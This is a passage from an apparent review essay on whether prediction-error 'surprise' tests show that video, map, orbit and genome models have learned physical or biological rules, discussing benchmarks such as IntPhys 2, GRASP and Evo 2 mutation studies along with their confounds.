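The highest recent scores on IntPhys 2 come from multimodal language models, a type of model that did little better than guessing in 2025. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon from the AI Dashboard, a public ranking of models. The Center for AI Safety runs the dashboard's tests itself so that all models take the same ones, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. GPT-6 Astra and the human participants both judged each clip without a matched clip to compare it with,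 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 19 points lower.

These scores measure the models' answers, not their surprise. A language model could notice that a ball is missing, reason in words that balls don't vanish, and answer correctly without predicting the next frame. The result shows that learned systems can now recognise many of these violations, but it doesn't support the claim that predicting video is enough to learn the rules.

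Published answers could also end up in a newer model's training data. Meta keeps the answers for the 344 held-out videos private, and models can be scored on them only through its *Leaderboard*. A high score there would be harder to attribute to memorised answers.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal activity of video models recognised impossible clips in IntPhys 2 with roughly 55% to 68% accuracy. Classifiers trained on video generators did about as well as those trained on models built to represent video. These classifiers learn from labelled examples of violations, so their accuracy isn't comparable with that of a surprise score, which requires no such training.

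### Matching sight with sound

In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced IntPhys-X, a test that a model can't solve from pictures or sound alone. Each item gives a silent video and two soundtracks, or a soundtrack and two silent videos, and only one option comes from the same event. In one item, the options differ only in whether someone strikes a drum two or three times. Other items are about timing, the size or material of an object, and the direction a sound comes from.

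People averaged 94.8% on these items. The best model built to represent sight and sound, the team's own JEP-AV, averaged 65.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3%. Most models were tested by comparing representations or asking a question. AVJ-WM, which predicts both pictures and sound, was given a violation-of-expectation test, in which its answer was the option that lowered its prediction error more.

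| AVJ-WM's accuracy | Real recordings | Simulated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 80.7% | 48.0% |
| Timing of strikes | 88.2% | 43.5% |

On real recordings, AVJ-WM did better than any other model in both tasks. On simulated versions of the same tasks, it did no better than guessing, although people found both versions easy. Its expectations evidently depend on features of real recordings that the simulations lack, rather than on a general rule that each visible strike makes one sound.

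Gemini 4 Argon had a similar problem with materials, scoring 79.0% on real recordings and 58.5% on simulated ones. The team suspects that the model recognises familiar objects and recalls how they usually sound. That strategy works less well when the clips differ only in material.

In the hardest items, the viewer first learns what some unfamiliar sounds mean. In one task, a ball is under one of three cups, and each sound stands for a particular swap. The viewer then hears a series of sounds, without seeing the swaps, and has to pick the picture that shows where the cups and ball end up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting the sounds doesn't help. People got 84.4% right, and no model did better than chance.

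## Is a video model's surprise about physics, or about motion and appearance?

A ball that vanishes as it rolls, or suddenly jumps across the room, breaks a rule of physics. It also breaks a pattern of ordinary video, in which patches of colour move smoothly from one frame to the next. Either violation could explain a model's surprise. To find out which does, a tester has to change the physics of a scene without disturbing its motion, or keep the physics and change something else.

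### Videos upside down and backwards

To separate physics from motion, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*) mirrored existing clips from left to right, turned them upside down and played them backwards. They argue that all three changes preserve the motion statistics, but the effects on the physics differ. A dropped ball still falls in a mirrored clip but rises in an upside-down one, and a ball that had rolled to a stop starts moving by itself when the clip is reversed. If V-JEPA has learned about gravity and inertia, its surprise score should rise for the upside-down and reversed clips but not for the mirrored ones.

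*Time-JEPA* (2026) tested whether V-JEPA's surprise reflects physics, using IntPhys and GRASP, whose 2,048 matched pairs cover eight properties. On GRASP, V-JEPA showed higher surprise for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as expected if its surprise reflects physics. On IntPhys it did the opposite, with higher surprise for mirrored clips but not for upside-down or reversed ones.

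Neither physics nor motion explains V-JEPA's response to the mirrored clips in IntPhys, because mirroring leaves the physics unchanged and, the researchers argue, the motion statistics too. V-JEPA must have responded to something else in those clips. Its lack of response to reversed clips is weaker evidence against the model, since a ball rolling at a steady speed looks just as physically plausible in reverse.

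The GRASP result supports the physics explanation, though it has other possible causes. Turning a clip upside down puts the floor at the top of the frame, which V-JEPA would rarely have seen in training. Playing a clip backwards avoids this problem because every frame stays the same. But objects in ordinary video speed up as they fall, and a model could learn that as a typical motion without learning anything more general about gravity. The conference poster's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how strong either result is.

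### A sphere above a platform or a gap

Hristov and colleagues kept the motion the same and changed whether it was possible. In their simulated clips, a sphere falls towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap, with a lower platform underneath to catch it. The sphere either stops at the height of the upper platform, which requires that platform to be solid, or continues down, which requires the gap. Each path is the same whether the upper platform is solid or split.

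The researchers made 256 configurations, varying the sphere's size, colour and starting position, the moment of contact and the camera position. For each one, they rendered every combination of platform and ending in three colour versions, which gave 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames, which end shortly before the sphere reaches the upper platform, and predicted the representation of the other 36. The two endings in a given setting share those first 12 frames, so the model made a single prediction for both, and any difference in error came from the later frames.

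| Error in the impossible clip minus error in the possible clip | Original colours | Hue shifted throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | −0.0067 | −0.0078 |
| Gap | +0.0069 | +0.0075 |

If V-JEPA 2 had predicted that solid platforms support objects and gaps don't, all four differences should be positive. Instead, the error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the differences were negative when stopping was possible and positive when it was impossible. All four are statistically reliable. This may be because the model predicted that a falling sphere would keep falling, whatever was underneath it.

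A strong difficulty with stopping could still mask a weak expectation about support. Adding the two rows cancels out that difficulty and gives the interaction, which is +0.0002 for the original colours and −0.0003 for the shifted ones. Both values are small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.0007 in each row. The clips therefore give no sign that the platform affected the model's surprise in the way physics requires.

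### One threshold for every scene

Outside the laboratory, a robot that used surprise to notice something wrong would see one sequence of events rather than a matched pair, so it would need a fixed error threshold for raising an alarm. Hristov and colleagues chose the best threshold on 24 separate configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of impossible clips that are flagged and the share of possible clips that are not, so guessing gives 50%.

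| Original colours | Solid platform | Gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible clips wrongly flagged | 100% | 38% | 69% |
| Impossible clips missed | 46% | 1% | 23% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% | 53.9% |

The threshold flagged every sphere that came to rest on a solid platform, although this is physically ordinary. When the hue was shifted throughout the clip, the overall figure was 52.4%.

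### Still frames and changed colours

Hristov and colleagues also tested what else can affect the score. They took 192 clips from Physion++, a set of simulated physical interactions such as collisions and toppling dominoes, and divided them into 16-frame windows. They then froze each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. A smaller version of V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error on the frozen windows than on the originals, even though a motionless scene should be easier to predict. On average, 84% of the windows in a video scored no higher than their frozen versions.

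Freezing a clip can introduce a physical violation of its own, since a domino can't hang halfway through its fall. But error can be high without any event. In an earlier pilot, six of ten unfrozen Physion++ clips contained a stretch with high error in which almost nothing moved.

Colour had a smaller effect. Shifting the hue of a whole window lowered the average error by 0.003, about a tenth of the difference that freezing made, and darkening the picture had a similar effect. Changing only the last four frames had no clear effect. In these tests the encoder processed the entire window before the program selected the context, so information from the frames to be predicted could leak into the prediction. The platform experiment did not have this problem.

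The researchers combine these and other tests into six checks for anyone who wants to call prediction error physical surprise.

| Check | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Possible and impossible events, using a linear probe on the representation | 58% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2 |
| Geometry | How far, and in what directions, changes of appearance and of physics shift the representation | A hue change shifts the first layer by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, and the last by 8% |
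| Action | Error for the same outcome after a correct and an incorrect action | Incorrect actions raise the error in all three models that take actions as input |
| Appearance and stillness | Error before and after recolouring or freezing | The error changes with both |
| Physical validity | Error for impossible and possible events within each setting | Wrong order on the solid platform |
| Calibration | False alarms and misses with a fixed threshold in new scenes | 53.9% balanced accuracy |

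A model can do well on some of these checks and badly on others. The probe scored 58% on V-JEPA 2, so the model's representation holds a little information about whether an event is possible. VideoMAEv2 scored 49%. When the team used only clips in their original colours, V-JEPA 2 fell to 55%, and its lead over simple colour and motion statistics was no longer clear. Measurements of the representation's geometry barely improved predictions of where V-JEPA 2's errors would be large. Hristov and colleagues treat physical validity and calibration as the decisive checks for using surprise in practice. That seems right, because only these two test whether the surprise score responds to impossibility.

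### Where the error occurs

Most video tests average the error over the whole picture and many frames, so a model can pass because of errors in a part of the scene where nothing impossible happened. Bordes and colleagues saw a hint of this problem when they plotted V-JEPA's surprise over time for one IntPhys 2 scene. Surprise fell while only the obstacle was moving, then rose when a ball entered and sped up, which is physically possible. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

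Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, isolated the error at the violation. For each pair of clips, they found the first frame in which the relevant object's outline differs between the possible and impossible versions. From that frame on, they marked the area where the two outlines differ and matched it to the small patches into which V-JEPA divides a video. The local score is the average error over the marked patches, and the global score is the average over every patch the model predicted.

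They trained a V-JEPA model on video from head cameras worn by infants and young children, and applied both scores to an early copy of it. They tested it on 150 pairs of clips from Physical Concepts, the dataset Piloto and colleagues made for PLATO.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Global score wrong | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

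The global score and the error at the violation gave different results on 43 pairs (28.7%), and each was wrong on some of them. In one pair, the error at the violation was clearly higher in the impossible clip (by 0.069), but averaging over the rest of the scene reversed the difference (to −0.017). In another, the global score was slightly higher for the impossible clip (by 0.0007) even though the error at the violation was lower (by 0.032), so the model passed only because of differences elsewhere.

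However, the accuracies calculated from the table are 44% for the global score and 47% for the local one. Neither is better than guessing, so part of the disagreement could be noise in a model that had learned very little. The table also comes from a stage of training when the two scores agreed unusually rarely. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before training began, on 59% shortly after the checkpoint used for the table, and on 89% again at the end.

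Results from better-known models are more informative. On clips about continuous motion, the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on children's head-camera video scored about 80% globally and 54% locally, so most of its apparent success came from outside the violation. A much larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video scored higher locally, at about 73%, than globally, at about 68%. These percentages are rough because each rule had an average of 30 pairs, but the first model's 26-point drop is hard to attribute to noise.

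Local scoring can mislead because the marked patches contain an object in one clip and bare background in the other, so the score concentrates on the place where the clips look most different. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models had a *lower* error at the violation in the impossible clip. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible clip contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not, which would make the impossible clip easier to predict. A crossed design cancels a difference like that, but restricting the area does not. Local scoring could also miss a genuine response to a missing ball, because V-JEPA's encoder mixes information from the whole clip into every patch and the response could show up some distance from where the ball should be. Reporting both scores, as Xu and Cai recommend, makes sense.

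### Teleporting and recolouring

Another way to separate physics from appearance is to compare a model's surprise at a physical disturbance with its surprise at a purely visual one. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model that predicts the representation of the next frame from recent frames and an action. They trained it separately on several simulated tasks and tested its surprise on three: TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms; PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block; and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Halfway through a sequence, an object either changed colour or jumped to a random place.

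Teleporting raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three tasks, while recolouring raised it less, and not significantly. Maes and colleagues conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical than to visual changes. That conclusion requires a direct comparison of the two effects, though, because a nonsignificant effect may still be large.

*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 100 matched events per task. It also tested Fork-JEPA, the researchers' own extension of LeWorldModel. To train Fork-JEPA, they restored the simulator to an earlier state, carried out two different actions from there, and taught the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. This gives the model direct evidence of what an action can and can't change.

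| Task | Model | Ordinary frames | Recolouring | Teleporting | Teleporting ÷ recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.069 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.007 | 0.43 | 3.20 | 7.5 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.010 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| PushT | Fork-JEPA | 0.009 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 3.4 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.004 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 |
| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

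Both models responded more to teleporting than to recolouring, but recolouring still raised the error more than twentyfold in every row, so both were clearly sensitive to appearance. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel responded to recolouring almost as strongly as to teleporting. Fork-JEPA separated the two much better there, and somewhat better in the other tasks.

The ratio of a model's surprise at a teleporting object to its surprise at a colour change can be compared between models whose errors are on different scales. It doesn't measure how much physics either model has learned, because nobody has a way to make a jump and a colour change equally large. More importantly, a model that had learned only that things move a short distance between frames would also respond strongly to a jump and weakly to a new colour. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that surprise isn't just about appearance,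 but it doesn't help decide whether it is about physics or typical motion.

### Is a sudden change of colour a violation?

The comparison also assumes that recolouring an object breaks no physical rule, which is debatable. Real blocks don't turn from grey to orange in a fraction of a second, and GRASP includes colour constancy among its rules. Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, also counts colour swaps as violations, along with sudden jumps in brightness, teleporting and reversed motion. Khan trained versions of LeWorldModel on video from farm robots. Adding depth measurements during training widened the gap in surprise between altered and ordinary clips, from 0.092 to 0.135 for colour swaps and from 0.114 to 0.247 for brightness. Khan presents this as better physical understanding, but allows that the extra training signal may instead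 have improved the model's predictions in general.

A strong response to recolouring counts against a model in Wu and colleagues' comparison and in its favour in Khan's. Both readings are reasonable, so a sudden colour change is a poor control. A colour change that lasts for the whole clip, as in Hristov and colleagues' tests, avoids this problem. A model that responds only to physics should then have the same error as it did without the change.

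LeWorldModel didn't pass this stricter test. In PushT, where the disc is blue and the block grey, Hristov and colleagues painted the block either blue or an orange chosen to alter the picture by the same amount. When they changed only the final frame, the error was higher for blue in 233 of 256 sequences. When they changed every frame, an average gap of 0.11 remained, down from 0.49. The higher error for blue may be reasonable, since colour distinguishes the two objects in PushT and the model may encode a blue block as a second disc. Still, the result rules out treating LeWorldModel's surprise as a measure of physics alone.

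### Choosing generated videos by their surprise

A surprise score can be useful even if it doesn't measure only physics. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2's surprise to improve the output of video generators, which often produce events that couldn't happen. The simpler method generates up to 16 videos for the same request and keeps the one with the lowest surprise. Another version, which takes more computation, also adjusts each video during generation to reduce the surprise.

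They tested both methods on PhysicsIQ, in which a generator continues a real filmed scene for five seconds and is scored on how well the position and timing of the motion match the real footage. Given three seconds of video, the generator MAGI-1 scored 55.2 without selection, 60.3 with the simpler method and 62.0 with both combined. Selecting by VideoMAE's pixel error (54.7) or by asking a multimodal language model whether the physics looked right (54.4) didn't help. When people compared videos side by side and had a preference, they judged the physics better with V-JEPA 2's help 55% of the time.

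This result supports the score, because the chosen videos matched the real motion better. They should have matched it worse if low surprise merely picked out videos in which little happened. Choosing among candidates also resembles a matched comparison, because they all continue the same scene and much of that scene's difficulty cancels out.

The results were more mixed on VideoPhy, where the generator starts from a written description and there is no real footage to compare with. An automatic judge passed 33% of MAGI-1's videos for physics, up from 25%, but the share that matched the description fell from 54% to 45%. Yuan and colleagues point out that V-JEPA 2 is not given the description. Videos that omit part of the requested action may also be easier to predict. People comparing the videos noticed the better physics but no loss of fidelity to the description, so the automatic scores may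 overstate the drop.

The chosen videos also flickered less and moved more smoothly. Generated videos tend to have visual and physical faults together, so choosing videos by a score that responded to the visual faults would still improve the physics on average. It would fail when a video had one kind of fault without the other. In the scenes with a solid platform, a program that kept the clip with the lower error would usually have kept the one in which the sphere passed straight through the platform. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

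### An unreliable score or missing knowledge?

Defenders of the video tests can fairly reply that a general difficulty with stopping, like the one in the platform experiment, can't raise accuracy on a properly crossed set of clips. They can also point out that V-JEPA 2 stayed above chance on IntPhys after Villar-Corrales and colleagues removed the flaw in the clips, which a fixed preference for one kind of motion doesn't explain.

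A second control is to test an untrained network. Xu and Cai's model scored about 50% on IntPhys before training and around 55% after it, so a network with random weights could not get the answer from the clips alone. But this baseline can't show whether a trained model has learned physics or just typical motion, and it is easy to forget when gains are small. *Time-JEPA* reports 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 points above a comparable model, and describes this as a sign of greater sensitivity to physical anomalies. In Garrido and colleagues' earlier tests, untrained networks scored between 54% and 58% on several GRASP rules.

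A third reply is that models that generate pixels also learn how pictures usually change, yet Villar-Corrales and colleagues observe that these models have stayed close to chance where V-JEPA succeeded. However, Cosmos scored 85% on the original IntPhys clips, which weakens this argument.

The platform experiment covers one family of simple rendered scenes, with few camera positions, colours and kinds of lighting. V-JEPA 2 would have produced the same results if it couldn't detect the gap in the platform, even if it had learned about support. The original V-JEPA got 98% of GRASP's support pairs right, which would be unlikely if it had learned nothing about support. However, GRASP's pairs are loosely matched, and the two experiments used different models. Running the same model on both sets would make the results easier to compare.

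A bad score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Prediction error adds together everything the model failed to predict, so larger errors about colour and movement can hide a small response to an impossible event. The error may also be measured in the wrong part of the network. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that surprise calculated from the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder distinguished possible from impossible clips better than surprise from the final layers, where it is normally measured. The paper suggests this is because the middle layers tie information about speed more closely to particular objects, while the final layers serve the training task. That experiment used the original IntPhys clips, so some of the advantage could come from the faint change in noise that marks the impossible ones.

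## What do such tests show in models of maps, orbits, genomes, molecules and weather?

In some fields the rules are exact, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rules a video model would need for everyday physics. A street map, for example, contains every legal turn, Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on a planet at any point of its orbit, and biologists know which three-letter sequences of DNA end a gene. A tester can therefore work out what a model that had learned the rule would do, and measure how far the actual model's output differs from that.

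Many studies in these fields, however, give the model an unusual or implausible input and look at its response, such as a route, a molecular structure or a forecast, instead of measuring surprise. A surprise score compares a prediction with an outcome, so the tester has to supply both the context and what happens next. Testing the response requires only the context, but the tester has to know what should follow from it. This test can also be harder to pass, because a model might correctly give an input a high surprise score and then continue badly from it if its training data contained nothing similar.

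| Model of | What the researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | They force the model to take a turn it didn't choose | Whether the rest of the route is legal |
| Planetary orbits | They ask for forces instead of positions | The predicted forces |
| Genomes | One or more letters of DNA | The change in the sequence's probability |
| Molecules | The place where a small molecule binds to a protein | Where the model puts the small molecule |
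| Weather | The starting conditions or the heating of the air | The forecast |

Of these tests, only the one for genomes uses a surprise score.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Manhattan taxi trips into lists of directions, each giving the origin and destination followed by moves such as "N" or "SW". They trained transformers to predict the next move without giving them the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes between two points, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks.

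All three models almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. But legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

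They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks its position should accept the same continuations for both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. If two routes lead to different intersections, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them, which they call distinction. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%, or a surprisal below 6.6 bits, so tests of compression and distinction closely resemble a violation-of-expectation test.

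In the detour test, a program sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and then let the model continue. The destination could always still be reached, so a model that had learned the street map could have found another route. The figures are percentages.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | Valid routes, 75% forced |
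|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with noise | 100 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 74 |

When detours were forced at 1% of turns, the model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%. It may have learned which turns usually follow one another on the way to a destination, a surface pattern that doesn't help after a wrong turn. Its training routes contained no wrong turns. The model trained on random walks, which contain many, performed well until detours became very frequent.

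Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their program matched each route to real streets where it could and added a new street only when it had to. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the model's map.

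### A good map and a poor sense of position

The errors may not have been random, though. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk model and concluded that it contains a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to encode a different intersection, the model usually made the right move for the new position, so it was using the map.

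They attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and the pattern for its current position weakens in situations that were rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. The routes used to reconstruct the implied map put the model in such situations, since they typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

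The model could also fail the compression test when it recognised a shared position. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found the correct shared intersection in the model's activity every time, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%, although the model still encoded the right intersection in 99.8% of cases. The model failed to keep track of its position over the long continuations.

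Strengthening the correct position signal during the tests raised compression from 52% to 69%. It also raised success from 63% to 72% on a harder detour test, which forces the turns to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This is good evidence that losing track of position causes some of the model's failures, but many remained even with the stronger signal.

The reply also applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% of intersections with the same accuracy, and the model never succeeded on the harder detour test. For that model, the original conclusion that a model can find routes well with a poor map still looks right.

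### Orbits without forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn this force. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect).

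A planet that suddenly left its ellipse would surprise both a model that had learned Kepler's geometry and one that had learned Newton's law, so an ordinary violation-of-expectation test couldn't show which the model had learned. A tester would need a case where the two predict different motion, such as a planet that a second star pulls off its ellipse. Vafa and colleagues instead trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. A model that already relied on Newton's law should have needed very few examples, but this model's predictions were poor.

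They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. The true law is

force = G × planet's mass × sun's mass / distance²

Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to the correct law. One was cos(cos(2.19 m)), where m is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for different data.

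The comparison model had an important advantage, however. By Newton's second law, the force also equals the planet's mass times its acceleration, so

acceleration = G × sun's mass / distance²

The planet's mass cancels out, so a light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same orbit, as long as both are much lighter than the sun. The transformer therefore had almost no way to work out a planet's mass from its positions, and it could not have predicted the force accurately across many solar systems even if it had learned Newton's law. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

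### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the 2025 model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and the model learned their order only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its representations of the bins had an R² of 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

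Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates and added some noise to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions a model could use, then used linear probes to look for Newton's forces and Kepler's ellipses in its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
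| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model with a long history apparently fits an ellipse to it and continues the curve. A model with two positions has too little information for that and works with the force instead. This is less of a discovery on the model's part than it sounds. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model that predicts the next position well from only two others has to calculate something very close to the acceleration. In these simulations, the acceleration also gives the force, because the mass is fixed.

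The models with the longer history predicted more accurately, but their representations were further from Newton's law, so a tester can't assume that the best predictor has learned the most fundamental rule. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the 2025 test, which adapted a model to predict forces from a few examples, so it isn't clear that their two-position model would pass it.

### Changing the letters of a genome

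Genomes suit violation-of-expectation tests unusually well because a tester can make two changes of the same size, one that alters a protein and one that doesn't. DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters called codons. Most codons stand for one of the building blocks of a protein, while a start codon marks where to begin and a stop codon where to end. Several codons can have the same meaning, usually differing only in the third letter, so changing one letter can alter the protein or leave it the same.

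Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, ran this test on Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its training included no explicit information about where genes begin or what codons are. The score is the fall in the whole sequence's log likelihood, which equals the rise in its surprisal.

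Across thousands of genes, the likelihood fell sharply when the researchers changed a letter in the start codon. Further along the genes, the falls repeated in a three-letter pattern and were smaller at the third letter of each codon, as expected from the genetic code.

They then compared types of mutation in 20 species of bacteria and archaea and 16 species with more complex cells. Changes that altered the protein, inserted an early stop codon or shifted the reading frame (by adding or removing letters so that every later codon is misread) lowered the likelihood much more than changes that left the protein the same. Outside protein-coding genes, deletions lowered the likelihood more in genes for essential RNA molecules than in the stretches between genes.

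The best evidence comes from organisms with different stop codons. Most organisms use TAA, TAG and TGA. In ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, only TGA is a stop codon, while in mycoplasma bacteria only TAA and TAG are. Comparing TGA with either of the other two gives a crossed design, because each codon is a stop in one group but not in the other.

| | TAA in the middle of a gene | TGA in the middle of a gene |
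|---|---|---|
| Ciliate | ordinary codon | early stop |
| Mycoplasma | early stop | ordinary codon |

Evo 2 distinguished the codes, so its surprise can't be due to one of the codons being rarer everywhere. For ciliates, it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of DNA around the codon, presumably to identify the type of organism. A model could still pass by learning how often each codon occurs inside the genes of each group, but to use those frequencies it would have to track the reading frame and the type of organism, which is a large part of what the rule requires. The result doesn't show that the model represents what a stop codon does.

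### Conservation and familiar species

Much of the pattern within genes could also come from the model memorising families of related genes. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so the important letters of a gene tend to be the same in related species. Suppose 94% of the related genes in the training data have A at some position, and each of the other letters appears in 2%. Changing the A to a G then adds log₂(94/2) = 5.6 bits of surprisal, even if the model has only memorised the gene family and has learned nothing about codons. The same change adds no surprisal at a position where all four letters are equally common.

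Brixi and colleagues note that Evo 2 is most sensitive in regions under strong evolutionary constraint. This helps it predict which mutations are harmful. Its likelihoods correlated with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins and RNA molecules work, in both bacteria and more complex organisms. But the same sensitivity makes the score poor evidence of knowledge that would carry over to an unfamiliar gene.

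Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. These viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, because they rely on their hosts to read their genes. Yet Evo 2's likelihoods didn't correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses work. Its ability to predict harmful mutations therefore seems to depend on training on related sequences. The test doesn't show whether the model's expectations about start and stop codons also fail in viral genes.

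Uneven sampling also distorts the likelihoods that models assign. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that models trained on protein sequences systematically give higher likelihoods to proteins from some species, whatever the protein, largely because databases contain more sequences from those species. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species accounted for 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

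Comparing a mutated sequence with its original cancels a model's general bias toward one species, since both come from the same organism, but not a bias toward the letters that well-sampled species use. If a protein from a heat-loving microbe has an unusual adaptation, a mutation that replaces it with the version common in other species could raise the likelihood the model assigns while making the protein worse.

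Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found a similar ordering inside protein models. The main direction in the models' representations runs from familiar cellular proteins through viral proteins to shuffled and random sequences, and a sequence's position along it closely tracks how well a model can fill in the sequence's missing parts. The representations also contain information specific to viral proteins that surprise scores don't capture. A viral protein may therefore get a high surprise score because it is unfamiliar to the model, not because it has a biological defect.

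### The right letters in the wrong place

A stricter test keeps the letters and changes only their position. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) does this with promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell's machinery attaches before copying a gene. Promoters in the bacterium *E. coli* contain two short signals, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. If TATAAT is damaged, extra elements can compensate, including a stretch rich in A and T, but that stretch works only if it comes before TTGACA. Cheng and Zhang wrote promoters with a damaged signal, versions with compensation, and scrambled versions with the A- and T-rich stretch in the wrong place.

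| | Prefers compensated to damaged | Prefers compensated to scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 60% | 46% |
| Hand-written model of promoters | 100% | 98% |

The genome models assigned somewhat higher likelihoods to promoters with compensation, but no higher when the compensation was in the right place than when it was in the wrong one. When the researchers varied the share of A and T in the surrounding letters, Evo 2's likelihood rose almost in step with it (a correlation of 0.96). The slightly higher likelihood it assigned to compensated promoters therefore probably reflects their extra As and Ts.

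Cheng and Zhang conclude that genome models in general fail to learn such rules, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. They tested only 50 scrambled sequences, so a score from guessing would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Their version of Evo 2 was much smaller than the 7-billion and 40-billion-parameter versions that Brixi and colleagues describe, and their sequences were only 100 letters long. A model that needs thousands of letters to recognise a ciliate may not recognise *E. coli* from 100. The hand-written model's success shows that the test is solvable, but the model's designers had built the rule into it.

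But lack of context can't explain every failure. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) gave Evo 2 up to a million letters of context and altered the sites that help DNA fold into loops. Evo 2's likelihoods did not distinguish these sites from matched random ones.

### A ligand that should no longer fit

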